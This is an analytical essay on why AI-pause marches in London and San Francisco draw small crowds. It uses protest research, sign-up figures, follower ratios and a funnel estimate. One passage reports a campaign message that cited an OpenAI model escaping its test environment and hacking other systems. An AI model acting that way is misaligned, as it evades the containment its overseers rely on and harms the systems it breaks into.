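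People may act on a different harm from the one that alarms them most. Transformer reported that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In the March trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms already happening or affecting others they felt responsible for.

Extinction also came last overall in an American study. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on six themes in October 2025, showing 1,063 Americans sets of four and asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Jobs came first and children second. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth. The study did not test environmental damage, so its result for jobs is compatible with the British one.

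This method can rank messages, but it can't show whether even the top-ranked message would move anyone, because respondents had to choose something each time. The study's focus groups give a reason to doubt that it would, since people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. Most of the researchers also worked for organizations that campaign or advise on AI and related issues, including the Seismic Foundation, which already favored talking about everyday harms.

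The researchers offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The peace movement of the 1980s is a counterexample to the first explanation, since nuclear war also threatened to kill everyone and huge crowds protested against it. Discussing a 1983 film about nuclear war, the researchers reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities. This is reasonable, but it implies that extinction messages about AI are weak mostly because the danger is unfamiliar. If so, they could become more effective as people see AI systems misbehave.

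The research firm Engagious found that focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded well to an argument that combined the two kinds of message (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The argument began with current harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes. However, the groups were reacting to a case for safety guardrails, and turning a dial in approval takes far less commitment than marching for a pause.

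People can also be wrong about what will motivate them. *How climate movements can use social media*, from the London School of Economics, describes research in which people said they preferred gentle, polite messages about climate action. But when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. This is a good reason to trust the British petition trial more than the American ranking, and to trust a count of people at a march more than either.

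The essay on extinction cites real protests as support for the British ranking. PauseAI's February march drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The data center's opponents were also much more likely to win, since one town can block a building but can't pause frontier AI. That may explain their success as much as the subject of their complaint does.

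Ostarek and colleagues, who also work at Social Change Lab, randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read one of five kinds of argument for protest rights or an unrelated text. Only the argument that protest works, illustrated with concrete victories, led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament, raising the share by 2 percentage points. The same argument changed attitudes the least. An argument about companies using the courts against protesters changed attitudes towards the current restrictions on protest the most, mainly by making people angry, but did not significantly increase clicks.

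This makes the case for anger less certain. The AI trial found that anger predicted action, not that it caused it, and people who care about an issue may be both angrier and more willing to sign. Klandermans's study of migrants suggests that anger and a sense of effectiveness are connected, because people who feel effective are also more inclined to be angry than afraid. To make sympathizers feel effective, a pause group would need victories to point to, and so far pause groups have far fewer than opponents of data centers.

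These trials are weak evidence of who will march. The roughly 1,000 people at the November march in London were fewer than 1 in 50,000 British adults, and a random sample of 3,500 people would probably not include any of them. A message can do badly with the average person and still be the best one for the few who would march. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act, and that community supplied most of the early marchers in San Francisco. Organizers who switched from warning about extinction to warning about water use could lose people who already come and attract people who don't want a pause.

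A randomized trial on PauseAI UK's mailing list could also test this by sending half the list an invitation about extinction and the other half one about jobs. With 50,000 names and 1% attending, each half would supply about 250 marchers, enough to reliably detect a difference if one email brought 30% more people than the other.

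## Why people who intend to go stay home

Some people decide to join a march and then don't go. In a 1994 follow-up to their work on the Dutch peace movement, Oegema and Klandermans distinguished two ways this can happen. They called it erosion when people change their minds about taking part, and nonconversion when people still intend to take part but don't.

Suppose Helen and Omar both sign up for an AI pause march three weeks ahead. Helen's sister calls it silly, two friends agree, and by the weekend Helen no longer wants to go. On Saturday morning Omar still wants to go, but his train line is closed and nobody he knows can give him a lift. Helen is a case of erosion and Omar of nonconversion. The organizer's list of absentees doesn't show this difference, but Helen needed encouragement weeks earlier, while Omar needed a lift that morning.

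### The Dutch petition

Oegema and Klandermans studied people who did and didn't sign a petition to the Dutch government against cruise missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that 18.2% of those who at first intended to sign had changed their minds several months later. Of those who hadn't changed their minds, 14.8% still failed to sign.

If nobody who changed their mind signed, 70% of the people who meant to sign did so (0.818 × 0.852). Out of every 100 who meant to sign, 18 changed their minds (erosion) and another 12 still meant to sign but didn't (nonconversion).

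Weak commitment contributed to both losses, and so did the influence of other people. Those who changed their minds tended to lack support for the campaign among the people around them. Those who still meant to sign but didn't tended to have little contact with others who had signed. Hardly any practical obstacle can keep a willing person from signing a petition for months, so people in the second group must often have forgotten or put it off, and a friend can help by bringing them the petition.

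A march should lose more people than the Dutch petition did. Signing takes a minute and can wait until tomorrow, whereas a march may require a train fare and most of a Saturday, and anyone who can't make it that day misses it. But the comparison holds only if researchers ask about both in the same way. Someone who registers for a march three days ahead has less time to change their mind than the Dutch signers had, and has already made a small effort.

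### Applicants who never went to Mississippi

Joining Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi, was far more demanding than signing a petition. Three activists, Goodman, Schwerner and Chaney, were killed, according to a Kirkus review of sociologist Doug McAdam's book on the volunteers. In 1986, McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew.

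A quarter of these applicants dropped out, slightly less than the share the Dutch petition lost, even though they had applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi. The most likely explanation is that applying took much more resolve than telling an interviewer that you plan to sign a petition, so less committed people didn't apply. The share of people who follow through therefore depends partly on how hard it was to commit, and organizers who make registration effortless should expect more absentees.

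Compared with those who withdrew, the people who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in conviction, because most applicants already believed strongly in the cause.

*Micromobilization* reports that 90% of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or a civic organization. But McAdam and Paulsen later found that past membership predicted involvement only if people had come to see themselves as activists and had friends or groups who reinforced this. So someone who once belonged to an environmental group isn't necessarily more likely to attend a pause march than someone who never joined anything.

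### Jobs, children and free time

Sociologists call freedom from job and family duties "biographical availability." The Freedom Summer volunteers seem to illustrate its importance well. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and 70% of those were teachers with the summer off, so about 7% had a full-time job to leave. Fewer than 10% were married, and 2% were parents.

However, these figures describe only the people who went, and recruiters relied heavily on college campuses, where most people were young and single anyway. If jobs and families kept applicants at home, the people who withdrew should have had more of these duties than the volunteers did, but that isn't among the main differences McAdam found.

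Other evidence is just as mixed. Wiltfang and McAdam (1991), whose results also appear in *Micromobilization*, studied the sanctuary movement, which sheltered Central American refugees in the United States in the 1980s. Availability predicted how much time members gave. But full-time work didn't hold back teachers and other professionals who had some control over their hours. Clergy, whose work overlapped with the movement's, were among those who gave the most time. The six-country survey by Mercea and colleagues also found that caring for dependents had no effect.

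*Micromobilization* also gives a personal example that helps reconcile these results. Its author used to travel to distant demonstrations and was arrested several times, but after having two daughters mostly phoned and emailed members of Congress. In March 2005, the whole family planned to attend an antiwar demonstration in Indianapolis, but the two-year-old developed a fever the night before and they stayed home. Parenthood had changed what kind of activism the author would consider, while the fever kept the author from a protest they fully intended to join.

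Availability therefore seems to predict how much time and risk people take on better than whether they turn up for an afternoon.

Some people who say they had no time to attend may have chosen to stay away. *I Don't Really Want to Be Associated With the Self-Righteous Left Extreme* (Stuart, Thomas and Donaghue, 2018) asked 112 Australians with an interest in social change to write about their reservations. Many agreed with a cause but disliked vocal protest. Others feared being associated with "extremists" or "professional protesters", or thought they would lose their independence inside a group. The researchers call this motivated inaction, meaning that people actively avoid a kind of action rather than fail to get round to it.

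The study was designed to find psychological reasons, so it can't show that they outweigh work or transport. It still gives organizers reason not to take excuses at face value. If Helen's sister talked her out of the march and she is too embarrassed to admit it, she may blame the trains, and the organizer may then hire a bus that she doesn't plan to take.

### First-time protesters

Verhulst and Walgrave, as summarized by Mercea and colleagues, found that newcomers to protest usually hear about a demonstration from the mass media, friends or family, and less often from an organization. Newcomers have no experience of protest, and many know few other participants. Both the petition and Freedom Summer suggest that such people are more likely to drop out, although most surveys of newcomers cover only those who showed up.

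The protest itself can also put people off. Stuart and colleagues cite a study of protests at the 2005 G8 summit, a meeting of eight major governments, in which experienced activists felt empowered afterward but some less experienced ones felt alienated. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time marcher's account of London's February march, describes similarly mixed feelings.

A large wave of protest doesn't necessarily change who takes part. In *Truly Exceptional?*, Wouters, de Vydt and Staes compared participants in Belgium's 2019 climate protests with the wider public to see whether the unusual momentum had overcome the usual barriers to taking part. They concluded that although the protests were exceptional in many ways, the participants were less so.

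PauseAI UK depends on newcomers more than most groups do. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) writes that a large fraction of its members had never taken part in grassroots advocacy. Miller considers this a strength because it interests journalists and makes the group more appealing to people who aren't very political. When sign-ups surged in September 2026, Miller told Foot that "huge numbers of people" were joining for the first time. Those recruits may well be less reliable than those who joined when the group was almost unknown.

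### How many people who sign up come

The show-up rate is the share of people registered for an event who attend it. Pause groups publish headcounts and sign-up totals but don't check one against the other, so the best available substitute is the headcount divided by the number of sign-ups. Figures exist for three protests.

The earliest case is PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on Monday, June 30, 2025. PauseAI's event page listed 100 people as "Going", and three days before the protest, Foot reported in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the group expected more than 100. Trazzi recalled in a comment on Miller's post that about 75 came, but a list of turnouts in the same comment seems to give 40 for this protest. Another estimate was about 60.

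PauseAI had 227 sign-ups for the joint march in London on February 28, 2026. Pull the Plug, the other main group, had a separate sign-up page. If the two groups brought equal numbers, about 150 of the 300 marchers were PauseAI supporters, which gives PauseAI a turnout rate of 66%. Miller thinks 150 is a bit low. One marcher guessed that Pull the Plug brought three-quarters of the crowd, which would lower PauseAI's rate to 33%, but that guess relied on sign-ups, and Miller says PauseAI had more of them than Pull the Plug.

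The event page for the San Francisco march of March 21, 2026, run by Stop The AI Race, shows "189 Went", which is probably the number who registered. The page for PauseAI UK's training conference, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), likewise shows "96 Went", but Miller wrote in a post that the conference brought together around 60 volunteers. If 150 people marched in San Francisco, attendance was 79% of registrations. The higher report of nearly 200 would put it above 100%, though that figure may have come from the event page.

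| Protest | Sign-ups | Attendance | Attendance as a share of sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 30, 2025 | About 100 | 40 to 75 | 40% to 75% |
| London, Feb. 28, 2026 (PauseAI only) | 227 | About 150 | 66% |
| San Francisco, March 21, 2026 | 189 | 150 to nearly 200 | 79% to just over 100% |

These percentages include some marchers who never registered, which inflates the show-up rate. Stop The AI Race told people on its page to "Bring a friend", and those friends may not have signed up. If 30 of the 150 marchers in San Francisco had not signed up, only 120 of the 189 people on the list came, or 63%. Counting only the peak crowd, on the other hand, lowers the rate. A reasonable guess is that roughly two-thirds of the people who signed up for the marches of early 2026 came.

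Late registration may partly explain why the rate is so high. Two days before the San Francisco march, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, wrote that about 140 people would be marching. If that was the number registered by then, a quarter of the final list signed up in the last two days and had little time to change their minds.

The average also probably combines a higher turnout rate among regulars with a lower one among everyone else. Miller estimates that PauseAI UK has perhaps 100 volunteers who "fairly reliably" take part when prompted. If all of them had signed up for the February march and come, only 50 of the other 127 people on the list would have marched, or 39%. Some regulars surely live too far from London or had other plans, so the real gap is smaller. But the overall rate could easily fall as newcomers come to outnumber regulars, even if the organizers do nothing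 wrong.

### What organizers do about barriers

Distance is the most obvious barrier. For the march of December 5, 2026, Pull The Plug invited supporters to gather friends and book a bus, paying whatever they could. PauseAI UK's local groups also help organize transport to protests. A shared bus is cheap, and people who might otherwise have gone alone travel with others who expect them to be there.

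Pull The Plug held a placard-making evening three days before the same march and provided food and materials. Newcomers could meet other marchers there, which is a good remedy for the isolation linked to staying home in the Dutch study. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* also let people choose a bloc to march with, such as trade unionists or students. Mills reported that hundreds of people came, but without a count of bus passengers or first-time marchers, it is impossible to tell how much any of this helped.

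PauseAI UK schedules protests around the same time as conferences. Miller finds it much easier to get sign-ups for an event with speakers, and then directs those people to register for the protest. PauseCon London ended with the June 2025 protest outside DeepMind's office, so volunteers from around the world were already in the city and had paid for the journey. The conference had around 60 volunteers and the protest drew 40 to 75 people, so the conference could have supplied most of the crowd. This is an efficient way to fill a small protest, but filling a large one this way would take a large conference.

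The date also matters. PauseAI moved a later conference, in Brussels, from December 2025 to February 2026 because several attendees and speakers couldn't come just before Christmas. In *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, PauseAI offered to reimburse people who had booked travel and couldn't get a refund.

Fear of trouble keeps some people away, especially those with children. In its invitation to the February 2026 march, PauseAI promised that the march would be legal and nonviolent, and that the organizers would work with the police to make it as "family-friendly as possible". Parents who can bring their children also don't need a babysitter.

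Organizers can also hold many local protests on one day, so that few people have to travel far. PauseAI planned protests in seven places across six countries for Saturday, October 21, 2023, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*. The American walkout of October 2026 had rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, but it took place on a Tuesday, so organizers were asking people to leave work. Splitting a crowd also makes each protest smaller. If 1,000 people are spread evenly over 50 towns, each town gets 20, and anyone who sees 20 people on a pavement may conclude that the movement is tiny.

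### Why perfect attendance would not fill the streets

PauseAI's contingent at the February march would have grown from about 150 to 227 if everyone on its sign-up list had come. The November march was larger, but its organizers have not published a sign-up total. If 1,000 people marched and they were two-thirds of those who registered, perfect attendance would have raised the turnout to about 1,500, still a tiny fraction of the roughly 7 million British sympathizers.

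Sign-up lists leave out people who privately meant to go, and many of them probably stayed home, so the true conversion rate could be far lower than two-thirds. But it would have to be implausibly low to explain the size of the crowd by itself. Suppose that only 1 in 100 people who intended to join the November march did so. Then 100,000 people intended to go, which is 1.4% of the 7 million sympathizers, or 3.3% if there are only 3 million. At least 96 in 100 sympathizers would still never have intended to go.

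Practical help could still raise turnout by more than a factor of 1.5, because some people rule out a march as soon as they see how far away it is. Someone in Leeds who would never have considered a protest in London might go if a cheap bus left from nearby. Calculations based on existing sign-ups don't count these people. Organizers could find out how common they are by asking all the passengers whether they had planned to come before they heard about the bus.

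## Online followers compared with street turnout

Far more people see criticism of AI online than join a march. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that a TikTok edit about people using the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes got more than 2.2 million likes, and links the edit to the movement around Pull the Plug. Pull the Plug's march with Extinction Rebellion on December 5, 2026 drew hundreds of people. If 500 people came, there was about one marcher for every 4,400 likes.

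That comparison is unfair because the likes could have come from anywhere in the world, the video was about deepfakes, and Pull the Plug may not have made the video. A better measure is the turnout-to-follower ratio, the number of people at a protest divided by the number who follow its organizers online.

### What a fair comparison requires

The followers and the marchers should be from the same country, because someone in Brazil who follows a London group is not going to attend its march. The follower count should also date from around the time of the protest. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in September 2026, so dividing its February crowd by its December following would make turnout look misleadingly low.

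Only followers of the organizers' own accounts should count, because including a celebrity who shares the poster could add millions of people who never chose to hear from the group. The counts should also all come from one named platform. Pull The Plug links to accounts on Instagram, TikTok, Bluesky and YouTube, while Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, links to Instagram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Instagram is the only platform on both lists, so a fair comparison of these two groups has to use it.

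Even a carefully measured ratio isn't the share of followers who marched, because some marchers don't follow the organizers. If a fraction k of the marchers are followers, then

share of followers who marched = k × turnout / followers

If everyone at the march follows the account, k is 1 and the ratio equals the share of followers who came. If only one marcher in ten follows it, a ratio of 50% means that 5% of the followers came. The ratio can also exceed 100%. According to Irreplaceable's page, a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, when the organizers had no online followers.

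### How many followers each ratio would imply

Platforms display an account's current follower count, so past counts survive only if someone recorded them. The pause groups have been better at recording turnout than follower counts. PauseAI's press release on the February march and Miller's review of the year both give the turnout but not the number of followers. In mid-2026, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the federation had no actual participation numbers until it adopted Activoice, a tool for emailing politicians.

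Without dated follower counts, nobody can calculate the ratio of turnout to followers directly. But multiplying turnout by 10 gives the number of followers at which the ratio would be 10%, and multiplying it by 100 gives the number at which it would be 1%. Anyone with a follower count from the right date can compare it with these numbers to see roughly where a group falls.

The table compares AI protests with four others: the school climate strikes of Fridays for Future, the No Kings protests against President Trump, the annual March for Life against abortion, and Extinction Rebellion's four-day gathering in London in 2023. The figures for Fridays for Future and No Kings come from the organizers.

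| Protest | Turnout | Followers if the ratio is 10% | Followers if the ratio is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK, London, Nov. 21, 2026 | 1,000 (highest count) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London, Feb. 28, 2026 | 300 (peak) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 21, 2026 | 200 (highest count) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London, Dec. 5, 2026 | 500 (stand-in for "hundreds") | 5,000 | 50,000 |
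| Extinction Rebellion, London, April 2023 | 50,000 (stand-in for "tens of thousands") | 500,000 | 5 million |
| March for Life, Washington, typical recent year | 50,000 (stand-in for "tens of thousands") | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Fridays for Future, Germany, Sept. 20, 2019 | 1.4 million | 14 million | 140 million |
| No Kings, United States, Oct. 18, 2025 | 7 million | 70 million | 700 million |

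The last two rows show that very large protests must have high ratios. For a 1% ratio, Fridays for Future would have needed 140 million followers in Germany, which has about 83 million people. No Kings would have needed about twice as many followers as there are people in the United States. If its organizers had 2 million American followers on some platform, the ratio would be 350%. That would be almost no evidence of how keen those followers were, because most of the crowd must have heard about the protest in some other way.

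For the pause groups, the numbers in both columns are believable. A campaign that can gather 1,000 people in London might have 10,000 followers or 100,000. Unlike No Kings, these groups could therefore have a low ratio of turnout to followers, and only an actual count could show whether they do.

### What distorts the ratio

Errors can come from the crowd estimate. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, describes marching in February with "thousands of other people". About 300 people were there at the peak, so taking "thousands" to mean 2,000 would make the ratio of marchers to followers nearly seven times too high.

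Followers abroad, by contrast, make the ratio of marchers to followers look too low. PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries, so many of the federation's followers could not easily attend a march in London. If a fifth of the federation's followers live in Britain, dividing a London crowd by its whole following makes the ratio five times too low. This should affect PauseAI UK's own account less, though people in other countries can follow it too. Even followers in the right country may live too far away to attend, particularly in the United States.

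Follower counts also include people who have lost interest. Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future both began in 2018, and someone who followed them that autumn may not have opened the app in years. Pull the Plug has existed only since the end of 2025, so its followers are more recent, and its ratio of turnout to followers should look better for that reason alone.

Not all followers agree with the group, either. Journalists and employees of AI companies have good reasons to follow an organization that protests against those companies. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that even among people who join, about half are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

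Adding up followers across platforms counts some people twice. If a group has 10,000 followers on Instagram and 6,000 on TikTok, and 4,000 people follow it on both, it has 12,000 followers, not 16,000. Counting followers on only one platform avoids this but favors movements whose supporters use another. A churchgoing movement with an older membership would have a high ratio of marchers to followers on TikTok, because hardly any of its marchers would follow it there.

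Recruitment through churches and unions distorts the comparison more than any of this. A parish that takes a bus to the March for Life every January can fill it with a notice after Mass, and a union can ask its members through their workplace representatives. Neither needs its marchers to follow anyone online, so k is small and the ratio can be very large. Suppose such a movement has 100,000 followers and draws 50,000 marchers, a tenth of whom follow it. Its ratio is 50%, but only 5% of its followers came. A pause group with 10,000 followers and 500 marchers, all of them followers, has a ratio of only 5%, even though it got the same share of its followers to march as the larger movement did.

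### A correction that reverses a ranking

Coalition marches cause a subtler problem, which the sign-up figures for the London and San Francisco marches of early 2026 can illustrate. Dividing each whole crowd by the organizers' sign-ups gives

London: 300 / 227 = 132%

San Francisco: 150 / 189 = 79%

London seems to have done far better. But the 300 marchers include Pull the Plug's supporters, and the 227 sign-ups don't. Counting only PauseAI's half of the crowd gives

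London, PauseAI only: 150 / 227 = 66%

San Francisco is now ahead, though London would have matched it if PauseAI had brought roughly 180 of the 300 marchers instead of 150. Either way, the raw figure of 132% is clearly wrong as a measure of PauseAI supporters' turnout.

Follower ratios need the same correction for double counting. If the December march had 500 people, crediting all 500 to both Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion would count every marcher twice. Splitting the crowd between the groups requires knowing which group brought each marcher, and people who follow both don't clearly belong to either.

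### A million members who gave almost nothing

The best evidence on how little an online following can mean comes from a campaign about Darfur, the region of Sudan where mass killings began in 2003. Facebook users could join the "Save Darfur Cause" through an application that let them recruit friends and donate. It was one of the largest Causes on Facebook at its height, according to UC San Diego's *Raising an Army of Armchair Activists?*

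*The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) analyzed complete records of donations and recruitment by the 1.2 million members of the Save Darfur Cause on Facebook. Unlike most surveys of activism, these records don't depend on people's memories. According to the magazine Trebuchet, 99.76% of members never donated and 72.19% never recruited anyone.

About 2,900 people donated and about 334,000 recruited somebody, so recruiting was more than 100 times as common as giving. The Cause spread well, but inviting a friend took almost no effort, and the friend could join just as easily and then do nothing more. Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism" in this case.

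The records cover only what people did through the application, so a member who mailed a check to a charity or went to a rally would look inactive. Giving money to help people thousands of miles away is also a different decision from spending an afternoon with friends at a local march. The 0.24% donation rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many followers of a pause group would march, though it is good evidence that a group can have a million members and almost no resources.

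Following a cause might even take the place of helping it. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* discusses the Darfur study alongside experiments on "slacktivism", meaning support that takes almost no effort. In these experiments, people were drawn to slacktivism when others could see their gesture. Someone who has already shown their friends that they care has less need to prove it by joining a protest. If this is right, a private sign-up to a mailing list should be a better sign of future help than a public follow, even though both take a few seconds.

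However, substitution matters only for people who would otherwise have done more. Most of the Darfur members had probably never considered giving money, so joining the Cause didn't stop them from donating. Their inactivity shows that membership meant little, but it doesn't show that membership did harm.

### Posting about protests and going to them

Other research seems to contradict the Darfur study. Valenzuela (2013), reviewed by Mercea and colleagues, found that social media use predicted taking part in street protests after accounting for people's grievances, values and resources. The people most likely to protest used social media to find political information, express their views and join causes. Boulianne and colleagues (2020) found that posting about protests was strongly correlated with attending them.

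Both sets of results can be true. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public attends a march, and one in 100 of the organizers' followers does. The followers are ten times as likely to go, so a survey will find a strong link between following and protesting, even though 99 in 100 followers stay home.

The studies also measure different behavior. Writing a post about a march takes some thought and invites a reply, whereas following an account takes one tap. Hsiao's study of a demonstration in Taiwan found the same difference between posting and reading.

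It is harder to say whether posting makes people march. Larson and colleagues (2019), cited by Mercea and colleagues, suggest that talking about a protest online could do so by bringing people into contact with highly motivated protesters, who push them to attend. A public promise to go is also awkward to break.

But marching also makes people post, often photos of their own placards. As with having activist friends, a survey can't show which came first. And people who care intensely will do both anyway. Valenzuela's statistical controls reduce this last problem, but they adjust only for what the survey measured, and two people with the same grievances may differ a good deal in how much they enjoy a protest.

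Looking only at posts written before a march would rule out the photographs, but not announcements by people who had already decided to go. Hsiao's contrast between writing and reading gives some support to the idea that posting itself has an effect, because keen people presumably do more of both, and reading made no difference. But writing may just be a better sign of keenness than reading is.

Enthusiasm probably explains most of the link between posting and turnout, with posting itself adding something. For a pause group, the number of people who tell their friends "I'm going on Saturday" is therefore a better guide to turnout than the number who follow its account. Organizers can also influence that number by asking everyone who registers to post that they are going.

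### Signatures as a middle case

Signing a statement usually takes more effort than following an account and much less than going to a march. It also means agreeing with a particular demand, which followers don't have to do.

The largest example on AI is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, at least 100 times the highest count of marchers in London the following November.

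Most signers had no pause march within reach, so that factor of 100 exaggerates how much harder it is to get people to march than to sign. The signers also endorsed less than PauseAI demands, because the statement would have allowed companies to keep improving AI that fell short of superintelligence.

The institute's own poll that October implies that about 175 million American adults supported an immediate pause. Even if all 100,000 signers had been American, fewer than one in 1,000 of those supporters would have signed. Unwillingness can't explain much of this gap. More than a quarter of the people in Social Change Lab's British trial signed a petition when it was shown to them, though they had just read about the harms of AI. Most supporters of a pause have probably never seen the statement, so the number of signatures reflects its reach more than how much people care.

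Some campaigns deliberately keep their lists of signatories short. Stealing Isn't Innovation, which accuses AI companies of training on copyrighted work without consent, has about 800 signatories, including members of the band R.E.M., according to IBTimes UK. The artists are well known, so their signatures help the campaign despite their small number, whether or not any of them would march.

PauseAI's campaigns fit the same pattern as the superintelligence statement. Da Rui and Fournes report that its first coordinated campaign, built around an AI summit in India, produced thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. PauseAI France, with a little over 100 paying members, helped generate an estimated 1,000 or more emails in a later campaign. Activoice lets people send a personalized email in under a minute, so one committed member who shares the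 link can prompt several emails, but the people who send them add to a march only if they turn up in person.

The Freeze AI petition of 2026 could have been the most informative case, because Irreplaceable's page had separate links for signing the demand and for joining the October 20 walkout. Comparing the two lists would show how many signers said they would leave work or class for a freeze, and a headcount would show how many did. However, the page doesn't give the number of signatures. Extrapolating from the San Francisco turnout to 50 sites gives about 1,200 participants, which would be 10% of signers if 12,000 people signed, or 1% if 120,000 did.

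### Few followers or reluctant ones?

Based on Foot's report, 20,000 to 90,000 people signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026. That is the closest thing to a follower count for any of the AI groups. Two months later, between 500 and 1,000 people marched, if "several hundred" means at least 500. The table compares these figures with those for the other groups whose size and actions are both known.

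| Online group | Size | Action | Number who took it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's registrations for Feb. 28, 2026 | 227 | Marched | About 150 | 66% |
| PauseAI UK's new sign-ups, Sept. 2026 | 20,000 to 90,000 | Marched on Nov. 21 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.6% to 5% |
| Save Darfur Cause, study published 2014 | 1.2 million | Recruited someone | About 334,000 | 28% |
| Save Darfur Cause, study published 2014 | 1.2 million | Donated | About 2,900 | 0.24% |

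The second row overstates PauseAI UK's turnout rate because it counts the whole crowd as coming from the September list. Some marchers had belonged for years, and others came with friends. If the 150 people PauseAI brought in February all returned, at most 850 of the November marchers were new, which is about 4% of the smallest plausible list and 1% of the largest.

These rates are low, but nothing suggests they are unusually low. About 5% of the Dutch opponents of cruise missiles went to The Hague in 1983, at the height of one of the largest protest campaigns in Europe. People who clicked a link in a frightening week in September had committed themselves to much less. PauseAI UK would need more than 400,000 British followers before a crowd of 1,000 represented as small a share as the Darfur donors did. That is over four times the most that "tens of thousands" could mean, though a following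 that large is possible because following is easier than signing up.

The evidence that pause groups have few followers is stronger. Even a list of 50,000 names is less than 1% of the estimated number of British sympathizers. Doubling the list's attendance rate would add at most 1,000 marchers. At the November rate of about 2%, a march of 100,000 would require 5 million names. No pause group currently has enough followers to draw a crowd that size, even if all of them came. The groups in the earlier table that do draw such crowds either have much larger audiences or reach people through schools, churches and other existing organizations.

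The same conclusion is more tentative for Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug, because neither has a comparable list on record. It is less certain for Pull the Plug than for Stop the AI Race, because anti-AI videos have a huge audience and Pull the Plug has had little time to turn viewers into members.

PauseAI UK has chosen not to prioritize widening its audience. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller argues that other organizations already spend heavily on mass communication and that progress in AI will itself drive the group's growth. That happened in September 2026, when news about AI brought in more names within days than the branch could have gained by handing out flyers. This approach also means that the size of PauseAI UK's following depends largely on events and other people's publicity.

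## Where the AI pause funnel loses people

At most about 1,000 people marched through London for an AI pause on November 21, 2026, or one in 54,000 British adults. In Klandermans and Oegema's model, that fraction is the product of four rates, one for each stage, and nobody has measured all four for any pause march. But indirect evidence is enough to estimate each rate, check whether their product roughly matches the turnout, and see which stage loses the most people.

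### An estimate for the November march

In the table, measured figures come from a count or survey of the thing itself, inferred figures come from measurements of something similar, and guessed figures come from little more than judgment.

| | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults | 54 million | 54 million | 54 million | Measured |
| Want a pause | 12.5% | 25% | 60% | Inferred from polls on related questions |
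| Of those, accept protest | 49% | 49% | 65% | Inferred from surveys of the whole public |
| Sympathizers | 3.3 million | 6.6 million | 21 million | Product of the rows above |
| Received a request to march | 21,000 | 55,000 | 105,000 | Guessed |
| Of those, decided to go | 0.24% | 2.2% | 20% | Guessed |
| Of those, came | 40% | 66% | 79% | Inferred from sign-ups for earlier protests |
| Estimated crowd | 20 | 800 | 17,000 | Product of the last three rows |

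The table gives the number of people who received a request, not the share of sympathizers, because the organizers' reach depends on their mailing list and their supporters' friends. Twice as many sympathizers in Britain would not have made PauseAI UK's mailing list any longer. At the middle figure of 55,000, about one sympathizer in 120 received a request, by email or in person.

That figure rests mainly on one sentence about the September sign-ups, in which Foot doesn't explain where the number came from or what signing up involved. PauseAI says that about two years after its founding in May 2023, the whole federation had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. A gain of tens of thousands of British supporters within days is plausible only if most of them did something easier than becoming members, such as leaving an email address.

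Nobody has recorded how many people decided to go after receiving a request, so those values come from other online campaigns. The low value is the share of the Save Darfur Cause's Facebook members who ever donated. The high value comes from ControlAI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have used its tools to send more than 10,000 emails, so about a fifth of them sent one if nobody sent more than one. Far fewer people would give up a Saturday to protest than would send an email. Because the high value is about 80 times the low one, the middle value is their geometric mean, which is about nine times the low value and a ninth of the high one.

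The middle values give a crowd of 800, which fits both Anadolu Agency's "hundreds" and the 1,000 or so in CiudadCCS and Mills. This is a weak check because the low values give 20 people and the high values 17,000, a range that covers almost any crowd PauseAI UK could have drawn.

Working backwards from the size of the crowd gives a narrower result. If 1,000 people came and they were two-thirds of those who had decided to go, then 1,500 had decided to go, or one in 37 of the 55,000 people who were asked. With a crowd of 500, it would be one in 73. Some marchers also come without being asked, up to 41% in Walgrave and Wouters's European survey. At 41%, only 590 of the 1,000 marchers had been asked, and about one in 62 of the people asked decided to go.

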